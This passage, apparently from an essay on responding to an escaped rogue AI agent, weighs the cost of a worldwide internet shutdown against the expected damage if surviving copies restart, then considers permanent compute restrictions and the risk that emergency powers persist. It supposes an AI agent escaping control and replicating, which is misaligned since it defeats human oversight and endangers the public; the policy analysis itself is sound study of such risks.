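At some point the restrictions cost more than the damage they can still be expected to prevent. If there is a 17% chance that copies remain, and a restart would cause $1 trillion of damage, preventing the restart is worth at most $170 billion. A worldwide internet shutdown would cost that much in nine days, even at Deloitte's low figure. Governments should then switch to cheaper restrictions on whatever the agent needs most, unless a restart would cause far more than $1 trillion of damage.

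For a large model, permanent restrictions might mean registering every server that could run it, checking who rents those servers and occasionally inspecting them. Most people would hardly notice. If the agent could run on a gaming graphics card, the restrictions would have to cover millions of homes, and governments would gain a permanent reason to inspect private computers. They might be slow to give up such powers. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but Carter's successors were still renewing the emergency every year more than four decades later.
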